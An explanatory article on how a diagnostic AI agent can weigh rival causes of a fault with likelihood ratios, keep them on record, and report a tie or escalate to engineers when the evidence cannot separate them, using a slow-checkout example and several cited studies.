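# How a diagnostic AI agent can withhold a recommendation and escalate when the evidence does not separate competing causes

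## What it means when evidence cannot separate two causes

A diagnostic agent, typically a large language model with access to logs, measurements and tests, reasons from the signs of a fault back to its cause. It proposes explanations, runs checks and recommends a repair. Sometimes two explanations account equally well for everything the agent has found, and if it names one of them anyway, people may repair the wrong thing. It can instead abstain, which means declining to give an answer or take an action that the evidence does not support. Often it then escalates, passing the decision to a person who has the authority, knowledge or access to settle it.

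### A slow checkout

A shop's checkout service slows down one afternoon. The diagnostic agent observes that customers wait several seconds at checkout and that the service's database queries take far longer than usual. It has two candidate causes, meaning explanations of the slowdown that it has not ruled out. Cause A is a slow database query introduced by that morning's software release. Cause B is a failing storage array, the group of disks that holds the database. Engineers would fix A by undoing the release, but they would fix B by moving the database to other disks.

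Before the agent looks at this incident, it assigns A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. These prior probabilities usually come from base rates. Suppose that six in ten of the service's past incidents with one of these two causes came from a release. Suppose also, for now, that exactly one of the two caused today's incident.

Bayes' rule states how observations should change such figures. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of one cause divided by the probability of the other. In the wording of the Leverhulme Research Centre for Forensic Science's *Bayes' rule*, a forensic-science text, the odds after the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by a likelihood ratio:

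P(A given E) / P(B given E) = (P(E given A) / P(E given B)) × (P(A) / P(B))

E stands for the two observations together. The likelihood ratio, the first factor on the right, is the probability of the observations if A is true divided by their probability if B is true. A ratio above 1 favours A, a ratio below 1 favours B, and a ratio of exactly 1 favours neither.

A slow query would slow both the database and the checkout, say nine times in ten. So would a failing array. The arithmetic is short:

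- likelihood ratio: 0.9 / 0.9 = 1
- prior odds: 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5
- posterior odds: 1 × 1.5 = 1.5
- probability of A: 1.5 / (1 + 1.5) = 0.6

The agent began at 60% for A and is still at 60%. The figure of nine in ten does not affect the result, because any number that is the same under both causes cancels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that, in this form of the rule, evidence affects the conclusion only through the likelihood ratio. When the ratio is 1, the whole preference for A comes from the prior. At a second shop with older disks, where only three incidents in ten came from releases, an agent that saw identical logs would report 30% for A.

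The estimate "60% likely to be the release" comes from the shop's past incidents, and the evidence from today's incident has not changed it. An engineer who reads it at the end of a long investigation will probably mistake it for a result of that investigation. It is still a fair reason to check the release first, and anyone forced to choose a cause should choose the release, but that choice would be wrong four times in ten.

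More evidence of the same kind does not help either. When observations are independent of one another given the cause, their likelihood ratios multiply. We would expect a slow checkout to produce customer complaints, abandoned baskets and timeouts on the payment page whatever slowed it, so each of these observations has a likelihood ratio of 1. Even after collecting fifty of them, an agent would have the same odds between the causes as before.

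A discriminating check would move the odds, because its expected result depends on which candidate cause is true. Suppose the shop's stock-control program keeps its data on the same array but does not use the new release. Stock control will be slow with probability 0.9 if the array is failing and 0.1 if the release is to blame. Finding it slow gives a ratio of 0.1 / 0.9, or one ninth, and lowers the probability of A, the release, from 60% to about 14%. Finding it normal gives a ratio of 9 and raises that probability to about 93%, and either result shifts the odds more than the other fifty readings combined.

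### Resolvable and structural ambiguity

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on simulated gene networks, names two kinds of ambiguity. When several causes fit the evidence so far, the ambiguity is resolvable if an available check could tell them apart, and structural if no available check could. The ambiguity in the slow checkout is resolvable if the agent can read the response times of the stock-control program. If it has no permission to read them, and nothing else it can measure would differ between A and B, the ambiguity is structural, and further work by the agent will not resolve it.

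Philosophers of science similarly distinguish between transient underdetermination, where the evidence at hand cannot settle a choice between theories but further evidence could, and permanent underdetermination, where no possible evidence could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives an example of evidence that rules out some explanations but leaves several others possible. Someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits both one orange with eight apples and two oranges with six apples. Looking in the shopping bag would show what the person bought, so the underdetermination in this example is transient.

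Structural ambiguity in diagnosis is a much weaker condition than permanent underdetermination. Some measurement would distinguish a bad query from a dying disk, but the agent cannot make it. Whether evidence is available therefore depends on who is investigating and when. Escalation is useful largely because a storage engineer who can log in to the array may be able to resolve in five minutes an ambiguity that is structural for an agent with read access to only one set of logs.

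Sometimes nobody can make the measurement that would separate two causes, because the evidence no longer exists. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined an aircraft engine that had failed from lack of oil. Maintenance records showed that an oil cooler hose and a gasket had never been replaced, although both replacements were mandatory. Either part might have leaked. But fire had damaged the engine too badly for investigators to tell why the oil ran out, so the official cause is oil starvation, with no explanation of what led to it.

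### Noise, unfamiliar cases and missing causes

An agent can also be unsure for reasons that have little to do with ambiguity in this sense, and they call for different remedies.

When noise obscures the difference between two causes, repeated measurements can separate them, but repetition doesn't help if every reading has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. Suppose the agent measures how long the database takes to save an order. The time would average 410 milliseconds under cause A and 400 under cause B, with a standard deviation of 50 in either case. If the readings follow a normal distribution, a single reading of 410 gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.02, which barely favors cause A. A hundred independent readings that average 410 give a ratio of about 7.4, because the ratios for the individual readings multiply.

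In an unfamiliar case, the agent does not know the likelihood ratio. For example, the shop may have moved to a new type of database last week, and the agent has no record of how that database behaves on a failing disk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rule can be used only if one can work out the likelihood ratios or at least put reasonable bounds on them. If the agent knows only that the ratio is between one fifth and 5, the probability of A is between 23% and 88%. Reporting 60% would treat the unknown ratio as if it were known to be 1.

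The agent is most easily misled when the true cause is missing from its list. The percentages so far assume that either A or B is at work. Suppose that two incidents in ten have another cause, such as a backup job that locks the checkout's database tables, and that this cause explains the slow checkout and the slow queries as well as A and B do. The probabilities are then 48% for A, 32% for B and 20% for the backup job. The agent now runs its discriminating check and finds stock control working normally. If the list contains only A and B, A rises to 93%. But the backup job would also leave stock control working normally with probability 0.9, the same as A, so A reaches only 67% once the backup job is on the list. The agent is right to rule out B, but that doesn't prove A is the cause.

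When the list of possible causes may be incomplete, the calculated probability of each cause is only an upper limit on its real probability. There is no general way to correct for this, because the correction requires the probability of the observations given that none of the listed causes is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that probability can almost never be calculated.

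### "Cause undetermined" as a finding

Several investigative professions have made the open verdict a formal result for cases where the evidence cannot separate two causes. Fire investigators in the United States follow a guide called NFPA 921. According to *Guide for Fire and Explosion Investigations*, an American Academy of Forensic Sciences factsheet on the 2017 edition, investigators form a hypothesis for each potential ignition source and have determined the cause only if "one and only one cause hypothesis survives" testing against all the data. If two hypotheses survive, the cause is undetermined, even if one of them describes a more common kind of fire.

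Fire investigations often end without establishing a cause. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Outside and Vehicle Fire Causes* lists 25.6% of outdoor fires and 21.6% of vehicle fires in 2022 as "cause undetermined after investigation". Based on the accompanying estimates of total fires, that is roughly 171,000 outdoor fires and 48,000 vehicle fires. Fires still being investigated are counted separately, under "cause under investigation".

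The scheme neurologists use most widely to classify strokes caused by a blocked blood vessel is TOAST, named after the drug trial that gave rise to it. It classifies a stroke's cause as undetermined if doctors found two possible causes, found none after all the necessary tests, or did not complete the tests. Only the first case is ambiguity between known candidates. The second suggests a cause missing from the list, and the third is a reason to keep testing. *A comparative analysis of TOAST and ASCOD criteria in etiologic subtyping* (Mohammed, Mabelele and colleagues, 2025) reports that 45 of 130 strokes at a Tanzanian hospital (34.6%) fell into the undetermined category, the largest of the five. *TOAST stroke subtype classification in clinical practice* covers a smaller group, in which experts left 15 strokes undetermined, ten of which had two potential causes.

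How often aviation investigators fail to determine a cause depends heavily on the kind of accident. In 2001, the NTSB counted only four accidents to large transport aircraft in its first 34 years for which it had not determined a cause. Those accidents get long and expensive investigations. Undetermined causes are more common in small-aircraft accidents. In a typical case, the NTSB's final report attributes the accident to an engine that lost power "for reasons that could not be determined". The report states that the engine lost power, which the investigators had established, without giving a reason for the loss. In *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, Bi, Wang and Ma (2026) turned reports like this into a test for language models in which the right answer is to leave the cause undetermined.

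One of the four large accidents shows why an open verdict can be useful. On March 3, 1991, United Airlines Flight 585, a Boeing 737, rolled to the right on its approach to Colorado Springs and dived into a park, killing all 25 people aboard. After 21 months, the investigators had two possible causes left, a malfunction of the flight controls or a rotor, which is a violent horizontal whirl of air that forms when high winds cross mountains. The NTSB set out both in *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain, United Airlines Flight 585*, adopted in December 1992.

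Unlike the two causes of the slow checkout, which fit the observations perfectly, the rudder and the rotor each fit them badly. Simulations showed that the rudder would have had to swing 20 degrees or more to make the aircraft so hard to control. The largest movement investigators could attribute to the worn part they found was 5.5 degrees, which the pilots could easily have countered. A rotor would have had to be ten times as severe as any on record, and flying through its core should have left a jump of several hundred feet in the recorded altitude, but the recording had no such jump. The flight recorder stored only five quantities, which did not include the rudder's position. The NTSB wrote that data on the rudder and the other control surfaces would have let investigators determine, with a high level of confidence, the effect of outside forces such as a rotor. Those data could have separated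 the two causes, but investigators could no longer collect them.

The Board thought a severe rotor was a more likely cause than the rudder faults it had identified. It still published the cause as undetermined and acknowledged that its examination might have missed a mechanical fault. It made recommendations to address both possible causes, asking for checks and a redesign of the rudder valve and for a programme to study dangerous winds around the airport.

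A second 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 132 people, and a third briefly went out of control in 1996. After these events and extensive new tests of the rudder mechanism, the Board revised its finding on Flight 585. The NTSB's *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision with Terrain, United Airlines Flight 585* (2001) gives the probable cause as a jam in the rudder's control valve, which most likely moved the rudder opposite to the pilots' command. Investigators had examined that valve the first time and correctly ruled out a related fault, but they had not yet considered this one. If they had settled in 1992 on the weather, which then seemed the likelier cause, the official record would have been wrong for more than eight years.

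### Three possible outputs

A diagnostic agent that can leave a case open needs more than one way to finish a round of work. It has three.

The agent should recommend a repair when the evidence has separated the causes well enough for that repair. This might be the case if stock control is running normally, A stands at 93%, and the agent has good reason to think its list of causes is complete. How much separation is enough depends on the consequences of a wrong repair.

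The agent can gather more evidence when the ambiguity is resolvable, meaning it can identify a check whose result would differ between causes A and B, or when the problem is noise and it can repeat a measurement. In the meantime, it keeps the case but doesn't recommend a repair.

If the agent cannot read anything that would distinguish the release from the array as the cause, it should escalate instead. Another hour of reading logs will return the same 60% figure, and the shop will lose another hour of sales. The agent should hand the case to someone who can get at the array or who has the authority to act without knowing the cause. It should not choose between the two causes, but it should report that the queries are slow, that either cause would explain this, and that the 60% figure was there before the incident began.

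## Recording rival causes and the evidence for each

An agent can report a tie between two causes only if both are still on its record when it stops. In a long investigation, the agent keeps shortening its own notes and may drop every explanation but the leading one. Several recent diagnostic systems keep the causes in a separate record, which the agent updates as results come in.

For each candidate cause, the agent needs to store the evidence for it, the evidence against it, anything it leaves unexplained and the missing observation that would test it. The record for the slow checkout might look like this:

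| | Cause A: slow query from the release | Cause B: failing storage array |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for | Checkout is slow; database queries are slow | Checkout is slow; database queries are slow |
| Evidence against | None | None |
| Left unexplained | Why the trouble began in the afternoon | Why the trouble began in the afternoon |
| Missing observation | Stock control's response times (A predicts normal) | Stock control's response times (B predicts slow) |
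| Status | Open | Open |

The tie is visible because the agent has entered each observation under every cause it fits. If it had noticed the slow queries while investigating the release and entered them only under A, the table would show more evidence for A than for B, even though the likelihood ratio is 1.

Neither cause explains the timing. The release went out in the morning, and the agent has no explanation for why the array would fail a few hours later. When none of the causes on the list explains a fact, the true cause may not be listed.

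### What a single probability leaves out

The shortest record is one probability for each cause, such as 60% for A and 40% for B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses two coins to show what such a figure omits. The first coin landed heads in about half of a hundred observed tosses. Nobody has tossed the second, which may be biased either way. The probability of heads is 0.5 for both, but only the first figure is based on evidence. A 50/50 figure records what philosophers call the balance of the evidence (how far it favours one side) but not its weight (how much evidence there is).

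Evidence can also be balanced because it conflicts. Suppose the agent finds that stock control is slow, which favours the array (a ratio of one ninth). It then checks how the database runs the new query and finds that the query reads the entire orders table. The probability of that is 0.9 if the release is to blame and 0.1 if the array is, a ratio of 9. The two ratios multiply to 1, so A is back at 60%, where it was before either check. An engineer who saw only that figure could not tell whether the agent had found nothing or had found two strong but conflicting results.

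Imprecise probability replaces the single distribution with a set of distributions, often called a credal set. The first coin then has the single value 0.5, and the second has the whole range from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each hold one distribution and update it by Bayes' rule. According to *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026), the randomness within each distribution captures chance, while the extent of the set reflects lack of knowledge. Researchers have built neural-network classifiers on this idea, and *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) cites early work that extends it to language.

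Suppose the agent doesn't know whether this shop's base rate of 60% still holds, or whether the shop's disks have aged so much that the second shop's 30% is a better guide. Its probability for A, the release, then ranges from 30% to 60%, and the slow queries don't change that range. If stock control turns out to be normal, the range moves to between 79% and 93%, so the release is the more likely cause whichever base rate is right.

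However, the width of the range is a poor measure of how much evidence the agent has. The two contradictory checks add evidence but return the range to 30% to 60%, where it started. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point with two equally reliable witnesses who disagree about which way a coin is biased. A range can also be too wide to be useful. If it starts at 0% to 100%, Bayes' rule will never narrow it, however many ordinary checks the agent runs.

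Defenders of single probabilities reply that the weight of evidence shows in how far a new observation moves the probability. If every bias of the untested coin is equally likely at first, a single head raises the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.67. After fifty heads and fifty tails, another head raises it only to 0.505. This works for coins but not for the checkout, where the next check will multiply the odds by the same ratio whether the agent reached 60% with no evidence or with two conflicting results.

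A plain ledger records the evidence in words. In the accident-report test by Bi and colleagues, the model writes a note on every turn with its current hypotheses, what the new evidence supports or weakens, and the next check that would help distinguish the hypotheses. The training examples include a ledger that marks each hypothesis as open, favoured or weakened, and cites evidence the model has seen for every change. When the researchers left the ledger out of training, the model's decisions to close cases depended less on the evidence.

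The three forms of record differ most clearly when the agent's checks conflict:

| Form of record | Before any discriminating check | After two strong checks that conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Single probability of A | 60% | 60% |
| Range for A | 30% to 60% | 30% to 60% |
| Ledger | A and B open; no evidence separates them | A and B open; the query favours A, stock control favours B |

The ledger doesn't show how strongly the evidence favours a cause. "Favoured" could mean 55% or 99%, which is too vague for a shop deciding whether to move its database. It makes sense to combine the forms by putting a likelihood ratio beside each ledger entry, where the agent has one, and the base rate on a separate line. An engineer can then see which figures came from today's incident, and can replace the base rate and recalculate if they distrust it.

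### How JustDiag keeps its record

Bi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *JustDiag!*, describe a system that investigates server incidents with a much more detailed ledger. A coordinating agent sends questions to specialist agents, such as one for storage and one for networks. The system stores their work as five types of object:

- evidence: an observation, with its source and the stretch of data it came from
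- finding: a statement based on one or more pieces of evidence, with a confidence between 0 and 1
- hypothesis: a candidate cause, with a status such as current best, plausible alternative or rejected
- claim: a checkable statement that helps to separate a hypothesis from its rivals
- assessment: a specialist's verdict on one claim (supports, contradicts or insufficient), with a confidence and a reason

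For the slow checkout, a chart of the afternoon's query times would be evidence, and "database queries are slow" would be a finding. "The array is failing" would be a hypothesis, and one of its claims would be "other programs on the array are slow too". If the storage agent has no permission to read stock control's response times, its assessment of that claim is "insufficient" and the claim remains untested.

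The system ranks the hypotheses by adding up the support for each one's claims and subtracting the contradictions:

Score(hypothesis) = sum over its claims of (supports − contradicts)

Each assessment's weight is its confidence multiplied by 1.5, 1 or 0.75, depending on the claim's priority. A specialist who supports a high-priority claim with confidence 0.8 therefore adds 1.2. "Insufficient" verdicts go into a separate total that doesn't affect the score.

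Bi and colleagues do not treat the score as a calibrated probability, which would match how often hypotheses with that score are correct. The score also differs from a likelihood ratio, because a result can add support to one hypothesis even if it fits a rival equally well. Because each further assessment adds to the total, a cause can score higher just because the specialists examined it more often. The published algorithm picks specialists each round to investigate the current best hypothesis, although the prompt calls for equal scrutiny of all hypotheses.

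After each round, the system puts the case into one of four states. The examples in the last column apply them to the checkout:

| State | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | One cause has strong support, with enough claims assessed, no important conflict and no distinguishing evidence missing | Stock control is normal and the new query reads the entire table |
| Provisionally resolved | One cause is clearly ahead but minor ambiguity remains | Stock control is normal, but nobody has examined the query |
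| Need more evidence | The evidence does not justify a conclusion, but useful checks remain | The agent can read stock control's response times and has not yet done so |
| Stalled | The evidence does not justify a conclusion, and further checks offer little prospect of progress | The agent can read nothing that would differ between A and B |

A stalled case still produces a report with the current best hypothesis, the plausible alternatives, the conflicts, the missing evidence and the recommended next checks.

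The researchers tested JustDiag on 66 real incidents from a very large data centre and compared it with a control version that lacked these recording mechanisms. A language model scored the results. JustDiag scored 57.7 for its final diagnoses, compared with 51.0 for the control, and 50.5 for its handling of evidence, alternatives and uncertainty, compared with 44.0. JustDiag completed 62 cases and stalled on three, while the control completed 65 and never stalled. JustDiag took about 45% longer than the control.

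The judge compared each diagnosis with an account written by the site's engineers. Many of the incidents had no fully established cause, so a higher outcome score means closer agreement with the engineers, not necessarily greater accuracy. The process score gives credit for recording alternatives and contradictions. JustDiag was designed to record both, so an improvement in this score was to be expected.

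One stalled incident, case 7, involved a flood of network connections, a heavy load on the server and slow disks. The control attributed the incident to the disks and marked the case resolved. JustDiag favoured the flood, which was also the engineers' explanation, but kept the disks and a memory fault as alternatives because one check needed to tell them apart was missing. An engineer using JustDiag's report would have started with the right cause instead of going to the storage, as the control's report suggested.

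In a smaller experiment on ten incidents, the researchers removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the assessment of claims, the average number of active hypotheses fell from 3.1 to 1.0 and the outcome score fell from 53.6 to 45.9. When they removed only the competition between hypotheses, the outcome score rose slightly, to 55.8, and no case stalled. With ten incidents, this rise could easily be chance, but the experiment provides no evidence that keeping rival hypotheses on record makes the final answer more accurate. It may instead help the system avoid conclusions that the evidence does not support.

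### "Not observed" and "observed to be absent"

An empty disk error log may mean that the disks are healthy or that the program that collects the errors has stopped. Suppose that, with the collector running, the log would be empty with probability 0.95 if the release is the cause (A) and 0.2 if the array is failing. The empty log then raises the probability of A from 60% to 88%. If the collector has stopped, the log is empty whatever the cause, and the probability of A stays at 60%. If the agent thinks the collector is as likely to be running as not, the probability of A rises to 71%. An agent that records only "no disk errors" cannot tell which of these figures applies.

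Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, recommend that a diagnostic workflow distinguish five results:

- usable evidence
- a completed observation that found nothing relevant
- an instrument that is unavailable
- restricted access
- a failure to collect the data

Only the first two are evidence about the fault. The others are gaps in the evidence, and they need different responses. For example, a person with more authority can lift an access restriction, but someone has to repair a broken collector. Du and colleagues also warn against treating a recent event on one machine and an older snapshot of another as simultaneous, so each entry also needs a timestamp. Their advice draws on experience with agents at Argonne National Laboratory's X-ray facility, but they do not report a test of this scheme.

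Language models often mistake missing information for a negative result. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, tested three models on 2,500 pairs of questions about whether something was missing from a record. Both questions in a pair listed the same facts, but only one record fully covered what the question asked about. For instance, a model can conclude that no paper at a conference has a certain phrase in its title if it has a complete index of the conference's titles, but it should answer "unknown" if it has only the top 20 results of a keyword search.

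With a plain prompt, Qwen3.5-9B wrongly answered "no" to 37% of the questions whose answer was unknown, Claude Haiku 4.5 to 41% and Gemma-4-12B to 76%. The models did worst when only the type of source implied that a record was partial. Haiku correctly answered "unknown" to 13% of those questions, and to 28% when the prompt explained the rule. Telling Qwen to prefer "unknown" when in doubt cut its unjustified "no" answers from 27% to 13% but raised its unjustified "unknown" answers from 13% to 31%.

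Min and colleagues also asked the models to write down, before answering, what the question and the evidence each covered. When the answer was wrong, the most common first mistake was in describing the evidence. These were fairly small models, and stronger ones may do better. A diagnostic system doesn't have to rely on the model for this, because the log search tool can report which machines and hours it covered and whether it cut the results short, and the system can store that with the results.

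### Causes that are not on the list

A record can be complete for every cause on the list and still omit the right one. JustDiag marked another of its incidents, case 6_2, as resolved after two rounds and attributed it to saturated disk writes. It had assessed every claim about that hypothesis and found no important conflict. The engineers, however, attributed the incident to a burst of incoming traffic. JustDiag had considered two rival causes, one involving the processor and the other memory swapping, but not the traffic burst.

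An "other cause" entry records the possibility that the true cause is missing from the list. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) includes one in an agent that diagnoses mechanical, electrical and hydraulic faults by asking the user questions. The agent cannot give this entry as its final diagnosis. If an answer suggests a new cause, the agent can add it to the list, but must name a component and quote the answer that supports it. The new cause gets a weight of 0.15, and the agent scales down the other weights in proportion. The weights are only rough measures of plausibility. If the user doesn't know the answer to a question, the weights don't change.

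In the slow checkout, a log showing that a backup job started just as the trouble began would justify adding the job as a possible cause. If the job were given 0.15, the same rule would lower the release from 0.60 to 0.51 and the array from 0.40 to 0.34.

Marozzo and Liò tested the agent on 100 cases from technical forums and scored every cause on its list against the solution reported in the thread. The best cause on the list scored 89.2 out of 100 on average, but only 79.3 when they stopped the agent from adding causes. The score for its final diagnosis fell less, from 79.2 to 76.5, so having a good candidate on the list did not guarantee that the agent would choose it. The test required the agent to name a single concrete cause in every case. An agent that is allowed to abstain can instead treat a strong "other cause" entry as a reason not to recommend a repair.

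### Two faults at once

The calculations so far have assumed that the release and the array are not both at fault. If the record has no entry for "both", evidence of two faults looks like a contradiction, as it did in the example where stock control was slow and the new query read the entire orders table. Suppose the agent gives "both" a prior probability of 5% and divides the remaining 95% between the release alone and the array alone in the same proportion as before. Suppose also that each of the two results has probability 0.9 if both faults are present. The probability of "both" then rises from 5% to 32%, with 41% for the release alone and 27% for the array alone.

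*ROBODX* (Dan, 2026) tested whether language models can find two faults in the navigation software of simulated robots. The model cannot see the code, but it has a list of candidate causes, some of which combine two faults, and a limited budget for measurements. Claude Opus 5.5 named the fault in 32 of 44 tasks with a single fault. In the 50 tasks with two faults, it named both in 10 and just one in 16.

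A reference procedure chose its measurements at random but used the simulator to predict what each candidate cause would produce. It found both faults in 47 of the 50 tasks, so the measurements were not the main problem.

In one example, the first fault made the robot steer back to its route too weakly, and the second removed a cap on its speed in turns. The weak steering alone made the robot fail six of 21 test drives and the missing cap alone made it fail none, but together they made it fail 16. Opus measured the robot's top speed on a long straight, found it was within the rated limit, and wrongly ruled out the missing cap. Another line of code also limits the speed, so the reading would have been the same with or without the cap, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 1.

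Dan then gave four models the same measurements, which were enough to identify the cause, and they named it in 27 to 38 of 94 tasks. When they also had the simulator's output for every candidate cause, they named it in 89 to 94. Their own predictions of that output did not detectably improve their results. It is therefore worth recording the result each check would give under each cause, preferably from a simulator or past incidents.

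The models may have scored low on double faults partly because the prompt never told them that two faults were possible. Dan therefore could not tell whether they were unable to find the second fault or tended toward simple answers. However, the list always included the correct answer, which made the test easier than a real incident in that respect.

A second fault can also survive an apparently successful repair. When Opus could see and edit the code, 49 of its 50 repairs to robots with two faults passed every test, but only 17 of those removed both faults. Most of the remaining faults were settings whose correct values were not in the documentation. Similarly, undoing the release might make the checkout fast enough that everyone stops investigating while the array keeps failing. The agent should keep the array on its record until a check that depends on the array comes back normal.

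## Testing whether the evidence favours one cause

Once the rival causes and the evidence are on record, the agent can work out whether the evidence separates them. It applies the calculation from the slow checkout to everything it has observed:

1. For each surviving cause, predict every observation, and note how much such readings normally vary.
2. Compare the predictions, and set aside any observation for which they differ by less than that normal variation.
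3. Work out the likelihood ratio for each observation that remains.
4. Multiply the ratios, without counting the same evidence twice.
5. If the product is near 1, report a tie.

The agent should make its predictions before it looks at the results. Otherwise it can usually find a reason why its preferred cause would have produced them.

### Comparing the predictions

Suppose the agent cannot read stock control's response times but can see whether queries are slow, how long the database takes to save an order, and how busy the database server's processor is. A query that reads a whole table keeps the processor busy, while a database on a failing disk array spends much of its time waiting for the disks, so its processor is less busy.

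| Observation | Expected if A (release) | Expected if B (array) | Standard deviation | Observed | Ratio, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries are slow | Yes, probability 0.9 | Yes, probability 0.9 | – | Yes | 1 |
| Time to save an order | 410 ms | 400 ms | 50 ms | 430 ms | Set aside |
| Processor load | 70% | 50% | 10 points | 62% | 1.5 |

If the readings follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation under both causes, the ratio for a single reading is:

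ratio = exp((a − b) × (x − m) / s²)

Here a and b are the values expected under A and B, m is the midpoint between them, x is the reading and s is the standard deviation. For the processor load, the exponent is 20 × 2 / 100 = 0.4, and the ratio is about 1.5. The product of the ratios is also 1.5, which raises the probability of A from 60% to 69%.

The shop chooses how close to 1 the product must be to count as a tie. If it treats any product between one third and 3 as a tie, it ignores evidence that would raise either cause from an even chance to at most 75%. Under that rule, the three observations leave A and B tied. A processor load of 70% would have broken the tie, with a ratio of 7.4 and a probability of 92% for A. The rule applies to the evidence from today's incident, not to the final probability, because a strong base rate can put one cause far ahead even when the evidence is tied.

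A program that calculates exact ratios does not need to set small differences aside, because it would give the 430 ms reading a ratio of 1.1, which is too small to matter. Setting them aside helps prevent a common mistake by people and language models, which is to credit whichever prediction is numerically closer. A reading that exactly matches A's prediction gives a ratio of only 1.6 if the two predictions are one standard deviation apart, 7.4 if they are two apart, and 90 if they are three apart.

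Ignoring small differences can also waste evidence, because many of them may favour the same cause. When the agent has repeated a measurement, it should compare the difference between the predictions with the variation in the average. By that standard, the hundred save times in the earlier example are worth using.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the observations are independent given the cause. Suppose four dashboards display the same processor reading. An agent that counts each display as separate evidence multiplies four ratios of 1.5 and gets about 5, which is outside the shop's limits. It then reports a probability of 88% for A, even though the other three dashboards add no evidence to the first.

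The general rule takes the earlier observation into account:

P(E1 and E2 given A) = P(E1 given A) × P(E2 given E1 and A)

Once the agent has read one dashboard, it can be certain what the others will show, whichever cause is true, so their likelihood ratios are 1.

Readings often overlap only in part. Ten processor readings taken a minute apart all depend on how busy the shop is that day. If each pair of readings has the same correlation r, then n readings carry as much information about their average as this many independent ones:

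n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.8, ten readings provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent readings. If they average 62%, the correct likelihood ratio is 1.6, and the probability of A rises to 71%. Treating the readings as independent would give a ratio of 55 and a probability of 99%.

An agent rarely knows these correlations. A cautious approach is to group readings that share a source or mechanism and count only one from each group. The agent should choose that reading before it sees the values, because picking the most striking one afterwards exaggerates the evidence.

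### Fault signatures and ambiguity groups

This calculation shows whether the evidence collected so far separates the causes. Engineers use a model of the system, often before anything has gone wrong, to find out whether any available evidence could separate them.

Model-based diagnosis starts from a description of how a system should behave and an observation that conflicts with it. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) defines the problem as finding the components whose malfunction would explain the discrepancy. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) describes a program that infers how a device should behave from its structure and the functions of its parts, then uses the differences between predicted and observed behaviour to guide its search for the fault.

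As an example, for this section only, the slow checkout has another possible cause, C, which is outdated query-planner statistics. A database's query planner uses statistics about the tables to decide how to carry out each query. If those statistics are out of date, it may read an entire table when a quick lookup would do. Engineers would fix this by refreshing the statistics, not by undoing the release or moving the database.

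The search relies on conflicts, which *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022) defines as sets of components that cannot all be free of faults given what is known about the system. If the new query, the array and the planner statistics were all sound, database queries would be fast. The queries are slow, so these three components form a conflict. A minimal diagnosis contains at least one component from every conflict, and removing any component would leave some conflict uncovered. This is the only conflict so far, so each of the three components is a minimal diagnosis by itself.

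Suppose stock control is also slow, and it depends only on the array and a network switch. Those two form another conflict. The array belongs to both conflicts, so it is still a diagnosis by itself. The other minimal diagnoses pair the switch with either the new query or the planner statistics. The method finds such double faults without anyone listing them in advance.

This kind of reasoning rules causes in or out without giving their probabilities. If the model describes only healthy behaviour, a normal reading does not rule out a faulty component, because a faulty array might still respond quickly. Ruling out the array requires a prediction of how a failing one would behave.

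A fault-signature table lists these predictions for every cause and sensor. Suppose the agent also has a sensor for disk latency, the time the disks take to respond. Assume that the orders table fits in the server's memory, so reading all of it does not slow the disks.

| Sensor | A: slow query from the release | B: failing array | C: outdated planner statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout latency | High | High | High |
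| Query time | High | High | High |
| Disk latency | Normal | High | Normal |

Each column is the signature of one cause. A and C have the same signature, which differs from B's, so they form an ambiguity group, a set of faults that produce the same readings on every available sensor or test. Without the disk sensor, all three causes would be in one group. A sensor for processor load would not separate A from C, since both make the database read more rows than it should.

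The evidence does not change the relative odds of causes within a group. Normal disk latency counts against the array, but if A was twice as likely as C before the reading, A is still twice as likely afterwards. The agent should therefore report "a query problem, either the release or the statistics" rather than "the release".

Allowing for two faults makes the groups larger. If the array is failing and the release is also bad, all three readings are high, just as they are when only the array is failing. B is therefore unique only if the agent can assume a single fault. Normal disk latency is still evidence against every combination that includes the array.

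The table describes readings at one moment, but the order of events can also distinguish causes. Sampath and colleagues developed a theory of this in 1995 for systems modelled as sequences of events, some of which no sensor records. A fault is diagnosable if, within a limited number of events after it occurs, the observable record always becomes one that could not have occurred without it. If a run with the fault and a run without it can produce the same record indefinitely, the fault is not diagnosable.

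Suppose the checkout database logs every change in how it runs an existing query. Outdated statistics would then lead to a logged change before the slowdown, while a bad new query would not. That log could separate A from C even though their signatures are identical. With logging off, the agent might see the same record under both causes however long it waited. In some incidents the evidence may still reveal a fault that fails the test, but engineers cannot count on it.

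### When different causal graphs fit the same data

An agent may also have to learn from data which part of a system affects which. Suppose that over 1,000 minutes, slow queries and busy disks occur together in 160 minutes, each occurs without the other in 40, and neither occurs in 760. The slow queries might be making the disks busy, or the busy disks might be slowing the queries. The data fit both explanations exactly:

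- Queries affect disks: queries are slow 20% of the time. The disks are busy 80% of the time when queries are slow and 5% of the time when they are not.
- Disks affect queries: the disks are busy 20% of the time. Queries are slow 80% of the time when the disks are busy and 5% of the time when they are not.

Both descriptions give the same four totals, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A million more minutes of the same monitoring would make the percentages more precise but leave the ratio at 1. To find the direction of causation, the agent would need a different kind of data, such as the effect of deliberately limiting the queries.

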